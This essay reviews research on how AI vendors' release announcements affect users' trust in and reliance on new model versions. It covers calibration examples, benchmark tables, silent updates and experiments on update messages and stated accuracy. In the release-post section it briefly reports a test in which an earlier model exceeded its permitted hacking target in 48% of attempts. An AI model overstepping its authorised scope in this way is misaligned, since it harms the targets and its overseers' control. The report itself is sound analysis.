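# How users' trust changes when an AI vendor announces an improved model

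## What would it mean to trust a new model version the right amount?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large language models, AI systems that answer questions, write software and do office work from written instructions. They often replace these models, and usually publish a post telling customers that the new version is more accurate or more capable. A customer who has read the post, or only its headline, then has to decide which tasks to give the new version and which to keep doing in other ways.

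Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, date the growth of research on this kind of decision to the 1980s, when psychologists and engineers studied trust in automated systems in aviation, banking and manufacturing. Very few experiments vary what a vendor tells users about an update and then observe what the users do, so much of the evidence on announcements comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

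### Trust and reliance

Most of this research takes its definition of trust from Lee and See's standard paper on trust in automation, which defines it as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024) follows Lee and See in basing trust on what the machine is for, how well it performs, and whether its method is sound. News of a better model mainly concerns performance, so "trust" from here on means the belief that the AI will perform well. Researchers usually measure this belief by asking for a rating. Reliance is the act of accepting the AI's output or delegating a task to it.

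*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) measured both in the same people. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Lay people answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms.

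Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason measure over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that the participant switched to, and under-reliance as the share of its correct answers that the participant refused. They count only problems where the participant initially disagreed with the AI, since people who already agree almost always keep their answer.

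Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across the three versions of the experiment.

Those correlations overstate how closely users' trust is linked to their behaviour. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped the decisions by trust score and correlated the group averages, which hides most of the variation between individual decisions. They also didn't assign trust at random. A doctor who doesn't know enough to judge a case may both rate the AI highly and defer to it, without the rating causing the deference. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer a user's trust from behaviour alone, none of their methods was accurate.

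How much people say they trust an AI can differ from how much they rely on it. They accept answers they doubt because a deadline is close, and they check answers they believe because a mistake would have serious consequences. So a survey showing that an announcement raises reported trust is weak evidence that people accept more of the AI's output.

### One belief for each kind of task

Calibration is how closely a user's belief about the AI's accuracy matches its actual accuracy. Srinivasan and Thomason asked users how much they trusted the AI in general, while other researchers ask how likely it is to be right on one particular question. For an update, it makes more sense to measure a separate belief for each kind of task, a level between these two, because a new version rarely improves equally at everything. The error in each belief is the accuracy the user expects on that kind of task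 minus the AI's actual accuracy on it, so a positive error means that the user expects too much.

Suppose three users give an AI small coding jobs and tax questions. They know from long use that version 1 gets 80% of the coding jobs and 70% of the tax questions right. The vendor then announces version 2 as a more accurate model. It gets 92% of the coding jobs right but still 70% of the tax questions. One user now expects 92% on coding and still 70% on tax. Another adds 12 points to both expectations and now expects 82% on tax. The third ignores the announcement and still expects 80% and 70%.

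What these beliefs lead to depends on the price of a mistake. Suppose that a coding job takes 6 minutes by hand, a tax question takes 12 minutes to look up, and a wrong answer of either kind costs an hour to put right later. Accepting the AI's answer pays if the chance of an error, times 60 minutes, is less than the time saved. For coding, the chance of an error has to be below 10%, so the user should accept only if they expect more than 90% accuracy. For tax the bar is 80%. Here is how the three users fare over 100 coding jobs and 100 tax questions:

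| User | Expected accuracy, coding / tax | Coding jobs | Tax questions | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 92% / 70% | Accepts all; 8 are wrong | Rejects all; 70 were right | 28 hours |
| Raises both beliefs | 92% / 82% | Accepts all; 8 are wrong | Accepts all; 30 are wrong | 38 hours |
| Raises neither | 80% / 70% | Rejects all; 92 were right | Rejects all; 70 were right | 30 hours |

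The user who raises both beliefs over-relies on the tax answers and loses ten hours compared with the calibrated user. The user who raises neither under-relies on the code and throws away 92 good pieces of work. This loses only two hours under the time values assumed here, though different values could change the ranking.

Even the calibrated user gets individual cases wrong, 8 in coding and 70 in tax, because a belief about a kind of task doesn't identify which answers are wrong. For that, the user needs a way to judge each answer, such as their own knowledge of the subject or a confidence figure like the one Srinivasan and Thomason displayed.

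Another user might expect the same accuracy from version 2 on every task. With equal numbers of coding jobs and tax questions, version 2 is right 81% of the time. If this user expects exactly 81%, they would look perfectly calibrated on a questionnaire about the AI in general. But 81% is too low to accept code and just high enough to accept tax answers, so they reject the good code, accept the bad tax advice and spend 40 hours, more than anyone in the table. General trust ratings, which are common in this literature, cannot detect this mistake.

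The cut-offs in the example are sharper than any in real behaviour. In Srinivasan and Thomason's data, acceptance rose gradually with trust. Still, if a user does have a cut-off, a large change in belief can have no effect while a small one has a large effect. In the example, a rise from 70% to 79% on tax changes no decisions, but a further rise to 81% changes every decision.

The three users also had an advantage over newcomers because they had seen how version 1 performed. Lucas and colleagues report that people who have not yet seen a machine work commonly assume it is perfect. Someone new to the AI at version 2 may start with an error close to 30 points on tax before reading the announcement.

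### What a release announcement contains

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The release post, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" and then presents demonstrations, praise from business customers, prices, and long tables of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. The tables compare the new model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and with competitors' models. *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for Anthropic's most capable generally available model, has much the same parts, with Fable 5.1 as the predecessor.

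The gains in both sets of tables are very uneven:

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Terminal-Bench Science (scientific research tasks) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| | AutomationBench (business workflows) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| | BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| | LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | RoboDojo Sim (simulated robotics) | 27.6% | 64.9% |
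| | Remote Labor Index (knowledge work) | 17.9% | 41.3% |
| | OSWorld 2.1 (operating a computer) | 83.5% | 89.3% |
| | AA-Briefcase (knowledge work) | 61.5% | 66.1% |

Some of the small gains are bigger than they look. On OSWorld, the shortfall from a perfect score fell from 16.5 to 10.7 points, a cut of about a third. But on LifeSciBench, GPT-6 Astra could have gained 40 points and gained less than half a point, while its score on the other science benchmark in the table nearly tripled. This resembles the coding and tax example, but within a single field. A biologist who reads OpenAI's phrase "a major advance for scientific discovery" and trusts the model more on every scientific task would be making the second user's mistake.

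Benchmark scores also differ from the accuracy a customer will get. OpenAI notes that its figures are the highest at any effort setting, which controls how much work the model puts into a problem, and that results in ChatGPT may differ slightly. Anthropic likewise reports scores at the highest available effort unless it states otherwise. Customers use the model on their own problems, often at a cheaper setting.

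OpenAI also makes broader statements outside the tables. It tells readers that they "can delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment", which is a very direct appeal for trust and reliance. The figure it gives next comes from a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible hacking task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a good reason to worry less about the model overstepping, but the test doesn't measure whether a tax answer is correct. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI also said at the launch that Astra can fill out a draft tax return from a W-2, the American wage statement. A demonstration like that shows that the model can do the task, but not how often it gets it right.

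Vendors state the limits of their claims more clearly in some posts than in others. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it listed fields in which the model was exceptional and then added "and many other areas", a phrase readers can interpret as they like. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* named the benchmarks on which the model led and added that it remained behind another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, on cybersecurity tasks.

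The most useful part of an announcement for calibrating trust is probably its advice on which tasks suit the model. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as best for ambitious technical work and advises customers to start with a cheaper model, Claude Opus 5.5, for most everyday coding and knowledge work. The independent writer Mowshowitz (2026) came to a similar view in the review *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI makes the same kind of division in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, recommending Astra for the "hardest projects" and Sol for "everyday work". Such advice sorts tasks only coarsely, by difficulty, but it at least discourages users from trusting a model equally on every task.

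### Announced upgrades and silent updates

In an announced upgrade, the vendor tells users that it has changed the model and describes the change as an improvement. In a silent update, the vendor changes the model without telling them. An announcement can shift users' beliefs about the model, in the right direction or the wrong one, before they have seen any answers from the new version. After a silent update, users still hold the beliefs they formed about the old version. If the new version is worse at something, they start out over-relying on it for that task.

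Silent updates are hard to document from outside, but something close to one happened around the launch of GPT-6.2 in November 2026. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that early testers had complained of unproductive loops and of tasks the model marked as finished too soon. OpenAI believed that some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements. If OpenAI was right, those testers had formed accurate beliefs about a different build from the one that went on sale. They were testing before release, however, so customers may never have used the earlier build.

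Whether an update is announced or silent also depends on who reads the announcement. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it made the model the default on Claude Max, one of its subscription plans. For a subscriber who never reads the company's news page or picks a model by hand, that update was silent.

Users also can't always tell from a version name which model produced an answer. OpenAI notes that the GPT-5.6 Sol in its chat product differed slightly from the GPT-5.6 Sol it offered to developers. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5.2 send many questions on biology and cybersecurity to older models. In most applications, those on biology go to Opus 5 and those on cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic discloses this, but a user who expects Fable 5.2's accuracy on a flagged biology question is basing their trust on the wrong model.

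### How long a version lasts

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). On September 22, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) compared the new model with Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2, a more capable model than Opus 5.5, followed 48 days later, on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5 therefore had two successors within five months.

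OpenAI moved faster, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on November 17 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*) lists versions 5.6, 6, 6.1 and 6.2 of the cheaper Sol model. Keverenge places GPT-6.1 Sol after GPT-6 Astra's September launch, so it was the current Sol model for less than eleven weeks.

That leaves users little time to learn how accurate the model is on each kind of task. Someone who always moves to the newest Astra and asks it two tax questions a week would have asked GPT-6 Astra about twenty before its successor arrived. At the example's 70% accuracy, about six answers would have been wrong, and the user would have had to notice them to learn this.

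## Does being told that a model has improved raise trust by itself?

Users have little time to test each version, so much of what they expect from it may come from the vendor's announcement. Experiments suggest that news of an update can raise trust ratings, and that a high accuracy figure makes people accept more of an AI's answers. The effect of the news alone is much less certain. When researchers announced updates to an AI whose accuracy had not changed, and participants could check every answer, trust did not measurably rise.

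### An update message after a run of errors

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, tested something close to an announced upgrade. They recruited 300 people online. Half identified shapes and half identified animals, with help from a simulated AI that gave scripted answers.

Half of the images showed familiar things, such as circles or cats. The rest showed shapes the researchers had invented, with names like "Scleratice", or animals that few people know, such as the markhor. For each image, participants saw the AI's label after three seconds and judged whether it was accurate. Nobody gave them the right answers, so they could catch the AI's mistakes only on the familiar images. On the unfamiliar ones, their judgments were right about half the time.

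The AI labelled three rounds of ten images, with 80% accuracy in the first round, 20% in the second and 80% in the third. (The paper also describes a single mistake in each of the good rounds, which would make them 90%.) After each round, participants rated their trust on a 12-item questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 7. Before the last round, four groups read a message in the AI's voice and a fifth group read none. Each group's message was either an apology, a denial of fault, a promise to do better, or news of an update to the model behind the AI's decisions. All four messages began by acknowledging that the participant's trust had fallen and ended by expressing hope that it would return.

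The bad round lowered average trust from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. In both tasks, people who had read the update message rated their trust after the last round about 0.71 points higher than people who had read nothing. This estimate adjusts for each person's earlier ratings and general willingness to trust automation. The difference was about as large as the drop after the bad round. Trust was also about 0.7 points higher with the update message than with the promise, and about one point higher than with the denial. Pareek and colleagues report no significant difference between the update message and the apology.

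Participants' comments suggest why an update persuaded them more than a promise did. Some found a promise from a machine insincere, or assumed the AI had already been doing its best. An update is a technical change that has already happened and doesn't depend on the AI's good intentions. One participant reported trusting the AI "almost completely again" after reading about the improvements.

Pareek and colleagues randomly assigned who read which message, and the AI was equally accurate for everyone in the last round. The update message therefore raised trust ratings, either alone or together with a six-second pause that the researchers added to make the update believable. The size of the effect is less certain because only 30 people read each message in each task. The standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.35 to 1.1 points. Two separate tasks gave almost the same estimate,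 which reduces the uncertainty somewhat.

Pareek and colleagues also conclude that the update message raised trust above its level after the first round. Their chart shows this increase, but they report no statistical test of it. The AI was no more accurate in the last round than in the first, so if the increase is real, it would have come from being told about an update rather than from better answers.

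A bigger problem is that the AI's accuracy actually rose, from 20% to 80%, after every message, so the experiment can't show how much of the message's effect would have remained without that improvement. One participant said the message raised their trust because they assumed an updated model would be more accurate, but added that the AI also seemed to do better afterwards.

Participants had also just watched the AI fail badly. The update gave them an explanation for the failure and a reason to think it was over. One participant wrote that they no longer suspected the AI of giving wrong answers on purpose. A customer who was happy with GPT-6 Astra had no similar complaint, so the GPT-6.2 announcement could have a smaller effect on their trust.

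Such a customer might still trust the new version, because trust in the old one carries over. In Pareek and colleagues' data, among people with equal trust after the bad round, those whose trust had been one point higher after the first round had, on average, almost half a point more trust after the last. This link held whichever message people had read.

Participants stated for every image whether they agreed with the AI, but Pareek and colleagues report only how the messages affected trust ratings. Their published results therefore don't show whether people who read about the update also relied on the AI more by accepting more of its labels.

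### Updates that changed nothing

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) came closer to the missing comparison in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, although they were studying how correcting an AI's mistakes affects users' trust. They showed 153 people 90 images in three rounds. A simulated AI had drawn boxes to mark the human faces, but had missed some faces and put some boxes on other objects.

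One group fixed the boxes and read that the AI would use their corrections to update itself between rounds. The other group only marked each result as right or wrong, and read that the researchers would receive their answers at the end. Within each group, some participants saw the AI's accuracy rise from 70% to 90%, some saw it stay at 80%, and others saw it fall from 90% to 70%.

The people who made corrections trusted the AI less and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose, held or fell. Participants noticed the changes, and those whose AI improved rated the change much more positively than the others. But a rise in accuracy had no significant effect on their trust at the end. This may be partly because everyone saw 18 errors in total, so the AI's record over the whole session was the same for everyone. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that corrections lowered trust because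 fixing an error takes more effort than approving a right answer, which makes errors easier to remember.

The people who made corrections had also read that the AI was updating, so either the correcting or the message could have affected their trust. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated the two, using the same face-detection task and keeping the AI at 80% throughout. As before, some participants fixed the boxes and others only marked the results. This time, the researchers told some people in each group that the AI was updating itself from their feedback, and the rest that their answers would be kept for quality control. Those who expected updates waited 45 seconds between rounds while the AI supposedly changed.

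The announced updates had no significant effect on trust, estimates of the AI's accuracy, or how much people thought it had changed. Participants had mildly believed the story, rating their agreement that the system used their feedback correctly at an average of 4.71 out of 7.

With 107 people in the analysis, the researchers could easily have missed a small effect. If about half of those people read about updates, the experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of just over half a standard deviation. It would probably have detected an effect as large as that of Pareek and colleagues' update message, which moved trust by about 0.7 of a standard deviation.

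The obvious difference between the two experiments is that Pareek and colleagues' AI actually improved. Honeycutt and colleagues' participants could also check every answer themselves, because anyone can see whether a box surrounds a face, whereas half of the shapes and animals in Pareek and colleagues' experiment were unfamiliar. The claims differed in strength too. Honeycutt and colleagues described a system that adjusted itself after feedback on just 30 images, about six of them with errors, and participants had to infer that it might become more accurate. A company that announces its most capable model yet is making a much stronger claim.

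The 2026 results also weaken the earlier finding about corrections. Honeycutt and colleagues state in their abstract that giving feedback lowered trust. But in the face-detection experiment, the difference in trust was not significant, and they do not count the difference in estimated accuracy as significant either. People who corrected boxes did more often judge that the AI had gotten worse.

In two further experiments, 144 and 94 people reviewed an AI that sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks. Making corrections had no significant effect on trust. The AI's accuracy stayed at 80%, but people came to think it was rising from round to round, even in the group that had heard nothing about updates.

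### The placebo effect of AI

A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient that can still make patients feel better because they expect it to. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues looked for a similar effect with an AI that didn't exist. Participants rearranged letters to form English words. Some read that an AI was adjusting the puzzles' difficulty to suit them, and others read that they had no AI help. Everyone got the puzzles in random order.

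The first experiment compared two imaginary AIs with no AI, and its final analysis included 255 people. One AI supposedly made the puzzles easier after errors and harder after successes. The other supposedly used a webcam to estimate participants' stress from their faces and heart rates. Compared with people who had no AI, only those told they had the error-based AI expected to do significantly better and rated their performance higher afterwards.

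In the second experiment, the researchers analysed 75 people who each worked both with and without the webcam AI. This time the imaginary AI clearly raised both expectations and later ratings. Participants expected to solve about 24 of 40 puzzles with the AI and 21 without it. They actually solved about 24 either way, so on average their expectations were accurate with the AI and too low without it.

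In that experiment, people who expected a larger benefit from the AI also tended to do better with it. Their confidence may have helped them, or they may already have had some idea of how well they would do. The comparison between the two conditions is better evidence, and it showed almost no difference in performance.

In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tried to reverse the effect by describing an AI negatively. They told 33 of 64 participants that the AI was unreliable and risky, and that it had lowered earlier users' performance and raised their stress. The other 31 read that it was reliable and had improved performance. Everyone then identified letters that flashed briefly on a screen, once with the AI supposedly active and once with it inactive. Participants expected to get more letters right with the AI active, and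 afterwards they believed they had. The difference averaged about 13 letters out of 200, and the negative description did not clearly reduce it.

The table separates what people expected, how they rated themselves and how they did:

| Experiment | Comparison | Expectation before | Self-rating afterwards | Actual performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, first | Error-based AI or no AI | Higher with AI | Higher with AI | 71.1% or 70.6% of puzzles solved |
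| | Webcam AI or no AI | No clear difference | No clear difference | 67.6% or 70.6% solved |
| Kosch and colleagues, second | Webcam AI or no AI | Higher with AI | Higher with AI | 61.2% or 60.8% solved |
| Kloft and colleagues | AI active or inactive | Higher with AI | Higher with AI | 90.1% or 89.4% of letters right |

Only the last difference in performance passed the researchers' threshold for a real effect, and it was less than one percentage point. Participants also responded about 7 milliseconds faster when they thought the AI was active. Customers' reports that they work better with a vendor's new version could therefore reflect their expectations more than their actual performance.

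Kloft and colleagues conclude that the placebo effect survives negative descriptions, but their follow-up experiment suggests that careless reading is part of the reason. All 90 people in the analysis saw the negative description, and 46 of them had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Those 46 expected less of the AI than the other 44, averaging 4.59 against 5.11 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means that the AI makes no difference. Asked how many letters out of 200 they would get right, the 46 did not expect a clear gain from the AI, while the other 44 expected to get about 20 more right with it. Customers can also read a warning in a release post carelessly, since nobody tests them on it.

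A description of a chatbot can also change the conversation itself. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) gave all participants the same chatbot but told some that it had caring motives, others that it had manipulative motives, and the rest that it had none. People who thought the chatbot had caring motives rated it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better-performing. In MIT News, the team explained that a description changes how people behave towards an AI, which changes how the AI responds.

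So a chatbot might do better for a user who expects more of it, perhaps because that user gives it fuller instructions. An announcement could then improve the chatbot's actual performance, which neither the puzzles nor the letters could have revealed. But Pataranutaporn and colleagues varied what people believed about the chatbot's motives, not its ability, so we can only guess whether news of an upgrade has this effect.

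The placebo experiments with puzzles and letters also don't closely resemble an upgrade. They compare an AI with no AI, while someone moving from version 1 to version 2 knows that both are AI. Any effect of the word "AI" on that person's expectations was probably there before the announcement. The imaginary AIs also gave no answers for participants to accept or reject, so the experiments could not measure reliance.

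### How much an accuracy figure adds

Vendors usually include numbers in their claims, and the evidence on how numbers affect trust is firmer. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of people in an earlier test. These figures came from four real models, but all four made the same predictions on the 40 cases in the experiment.

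Before participants had any report of the model's performance, those who had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its predictions more often than the rest. The researchers found little sign of a difference between the 90% and 95% groups, or among the groups given 60%, 70% or no figure. Switching seems to jump somewhere between 70% and 90% rather than rise steadily with stated accuracy. Users may therefore hardly react when a vendor announces an improvement from 90% to 95%, even though the model makes half as many errors.

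Even where the figure did matter, it explained only 6.1% of the variation in how often participants switched and 4.9% of the variation in their trust ratings. Yin and colleagues also paid some participants ten cents for each correct prediction to see whether people with money at stake would respond differently, but the bonus made no significant difference.

Halfway through, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was 80%. After that, the figure they had read at the start accounted for only 1.4% of the variation in switching and 0.8% of the variation in trust ratings. Agreement with the model rose in every group, even among people who had read 95%, probably because participants had learned how they compared with the model. Only 68 of the 1,994 had scored as well as the model or better.

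That comparison also affects how to judge the people who followed the model because of an inflated accuracy figure. When a person and a model disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If the model is right more often overall, it must also be right in more than half of the disagreements. So nearly all of these participants would, on average, have gained by switching more often. The claim of 95% accuracy was too high for the cases they saw, but it probably pushed most of them towards better decisions. Yin and colleagues do not report switches to right and wrong predictions separately, so their data can't confirm this.

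In two further experiments, the researchers varied the score that participants saw at the halfway point. Whether people had originally read 60% or 90% still mattered after a score of 100%, but made no significant difference after a score of 55%. When the original figures were further apart, at 50% and 90%, they still had some influence even after a score of 55%.

A vendor's figure may affect trust for longer outside the laboratory. Yin and colleagues gave participants an exact score for the model, while ordinary users must judge it from answers they often can't check. Each participant also read only one figure. Release posts put the old and new scores side by side, which could make a modest gain look more important.

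In these experiments, researchers never showed two groups identical output and told only one group that it came from a newer, more accurate model. That comparison would separate the effect of the word "newer" from the effects of a number, a real improvement or the presence of AI.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, also studied the confidence a model attaches to each prediction. According to the summary in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), stated and observed accuracy both influenced trust substantially, while confidence had little effect.

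A change that has little effect on people's trust may still affect their behaviour. Nizri and colleagues showed people a model's estimate of the chance of rain and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In a second task, people saw the estimated chance that a borrower would repay a loan and said how willing they were to approve the loan. The researchers varied how they converted the model's raw output into the percentages they showed.

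One method that Nizri and colleagues used first made the percentages match how often the events happened. It then adjusted them for a tendency, known from behavioural economics, to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The adjustment formula implies that people act on a stated 90% as if it were about 79%. People's decisions followed the model's predictions significantly more closely with this method than with any of the others. Their trust ratings were much the same across methods, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference.

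## Do users expect a claimed improvement to reach tasks it was not shown on?

Vendors show an improvement on some tasks, but customers use the model for many others. Someone who reads that a new version is better at coding has to judge whether it is also better at tax questions. Expecting no change would be a mistake if models that get better at coding usually get better at tax too. Users overgeneralize only if they expect more improvement on other tasks than models usually show.

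In the earlier example, version 2 was 12 points more accurate than version 1 at coding. Suppose that in past releases, a 12-point gain in coding came with an average gain of 3 points in tax. A user who hears only about the coding gain should then expect a 3-point gain in tax. Expecting 12 points would be overgeneralizing, and expecting none would be undergeneralizing, even though tax accuracy happened not to change in this release.

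### How far models' abilities move together

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed the benchmark scores that the independent tester Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026. Across the 96 leaderboard entries with scores on all twelve benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.79. The four benchmarks that imitate paid work or the use of software tools correlated with the other eight almost as strongly as with one another. At a correlation of 0.79, knowing a model's score on one benchmark cuts the typical error in predicting its score on another by almost 40%.

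Other studies found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, but its scores also came from Artificial Analysis, so it is not independent evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews older work that found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

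All these figures compare how good different models are, while an announcement is about how much one model has changed. Scores on two tasks can be closely correlated even when a large gain on one comes with a small gain on the other. For example, suppose five successive versions score 50, 60, 62, 72 and 74 on coding, and 50, 52, 62, 64 and 74 on tax. The scores have a correlation of 0.90 because both rise over time, but every release that adds 10 points to one adds only 2 to the other.

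Real models probably lie somewhere between that example and the leaderboard figures. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for half of the variation in the dominant factor. When Zhu removed the trend over time from every benchmark, that factor's share of the variation shared by the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu also cites Kearns's analysis of an older leaderboard, where removing the gains expected from larger models lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. A correlation of 0.48 reduces the error in predicting one score from another by only about 12%.

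*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared models released within the same period, which also removes part of the trend. The average correlation between four benchmarks was 0.90 among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 0.43 among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when vendors began to sell models that reason step by step before answering. Four models are far too few to establish a decline, and the newest models scored close to the maximum on some of the benchmarks, which leaves little variation to correlate. Zhu's larger and later sample still has one dominant factor.

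Some models also specialise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single capability score that predicts its benchmark results well. But it also describes an analysis by Burnham that found a second pattern, strong coding with weak vision and maths, which was common in Anthropic's Claude models at the time. For such a model, a reported improvement in coding is weaker evidence of better maths than the average correlation suggests.

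A single upgrade can also be very uneven, as GPT-6 Astra's science benchmarks showed. A reader who has seen only a large gain on one benchmark should therefore expect most other tasks to improve, but usually by much less, and should be unsure about any particular task.

### Carry-over from one task to the next

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how far people carry a belief about an AI from one kind of task to another. In the study, 240 American adults worked with one simulated AI assistant on three tasks in random order. The AI was right 30% of the time when judging whether sentences were grammatical, 60% when planning a day of travel, and 90% when answering everyday questions about pictures.

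Each task had ten rounds, for 7,200 decisions in all. In each round, participants either answered the question themselves or let the AI answer it. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time. They also gave this estimate at the start of each task, before seeing the AI attempt it.

People who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people carry their impressions of an AI into unrelated tasks. But the pattern could also arise because some people expect more of AI than others do. If an optimist put the AI at 80% before and after every task and a pessimist put it at 50%, a high belief after one task would go with a high belief before the next, although neither had learned anything.

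The paper and its appendix contain several analyses that help to separate the two explanations:

| What predicts the starting belief | Rise in starting belief per 10 points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Belief after the previous task, everyone pooled | 4.3 | 3.4 to 5.2 |
| The same, partly adjusted for each person's general level | 3.0 | 2.1 to 3.8 |
| The same, comparing each person only with themselves | 0.4 | –0.6 to 1.4 |
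| The AI's accuracy on the previous task | 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.3 |

The analysis in the third row removes all stable differences between people, and the carry-over almost disappears. This suggests that much of the headline result comes from some people being consistently more optimistic about AI than others. Controlling for people's knowledge of AI and their enjoyment of thinking did not reduce the carry-over, but those two traits account for only a small part of someone's optimism about AI.

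But comparing people only with themselves probably understates the carry-over, because the analysis has just two starting beliefs per person, for the second task and the third. Someone who happens to begin the second task with unusually high hopes will probably finish it with a fairly high belief and then begin the third at their usual level. In this analysis, that looks like a high belief leading to a lower one, which hides some of the real carry-over.

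The AI's accuracy on the previous task is better evidence of learning, because the random task order determined it. People who came to travel planning from the picture questions, where the AI was right 90% of the time, started with expectations about 5 points higher than those who came from grammar, where it was right 30% of the time. Beliefs rarely change as much as accuracy does. If they changed half as much, each 10-point rise in belief about one task would raise expectations for the next by about 1.8 points. So people seem to learn about one task from another, but less than the headline figure suggests. However, each level of accuracy always came with the same task, so something else about the picture questions could have raised expectations.

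Real AI models' abilities are correlated across tasks, so Biswas and colleagues are too strict in treating any carry-over of belief between their three unrelated tasks as a departure from rationality. In their data, a belief one standard deviation higher after one task was associated with a starting belief about a third of a standard deviation higher on the next. The correlations between real models' scores are larger than that, even after analysts remove the gains from time or model size. The comparison is crude, because ten answers are a much noisier guide to ability than a benchmark score, but it gives no reason to think that these participants overgeneralized.

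The effect on reliance was probably also small. Participants who thought the AI was 10 points more accurate had about 20% higher odds of letting it answer, so a carry-over of 3 points would raise the odds by about 6%.

### One ability or several

A direct test would measure how closely people think an AI's abilities are related and compare that with how closely they are actually related. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) came close. In this study, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either an AI or another person. Two thirds of the participants then saw the real scores.

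Participants who never saw the real scores expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3 points out of 12, and another person by only 0.8. They were also less inclined to think the AI would do badly where they had done badly.

Kelly and colleagues studied beliefs about each topic using item response theory, a method for scoring exams. It explains the number of right answers by the test-taker's ability minus the difficulty of the questions. They applied it to participants' estimates to infer how much ability each participant attributed to the AI or the other person. One version assumed a single ability, and another assumed a separate ability for each topic. The researchers then checked which version better predicted the estimates in each participant's last four sets.

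The version of the model with a separate ability for each topic gave participants' actual estimates an average probability of about 18%, compared with 16% for the version with a single ability and 8% for a random guess. So participants noticed that the AI was better at some topics than at others, but they thought its abilities were much more closely related than another person's. Even after four rounds of feedback, their estimates for the AI's strongest and weakest topics were too close together.

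The mistake was clearest for the less accurate AI. After seeing its first scores, participants lowered their expectations by a similar amount in all four topics. They had already been underestimating it in maths and video games, so the disappointing scores in other topics made their estimates for those two less accurate.

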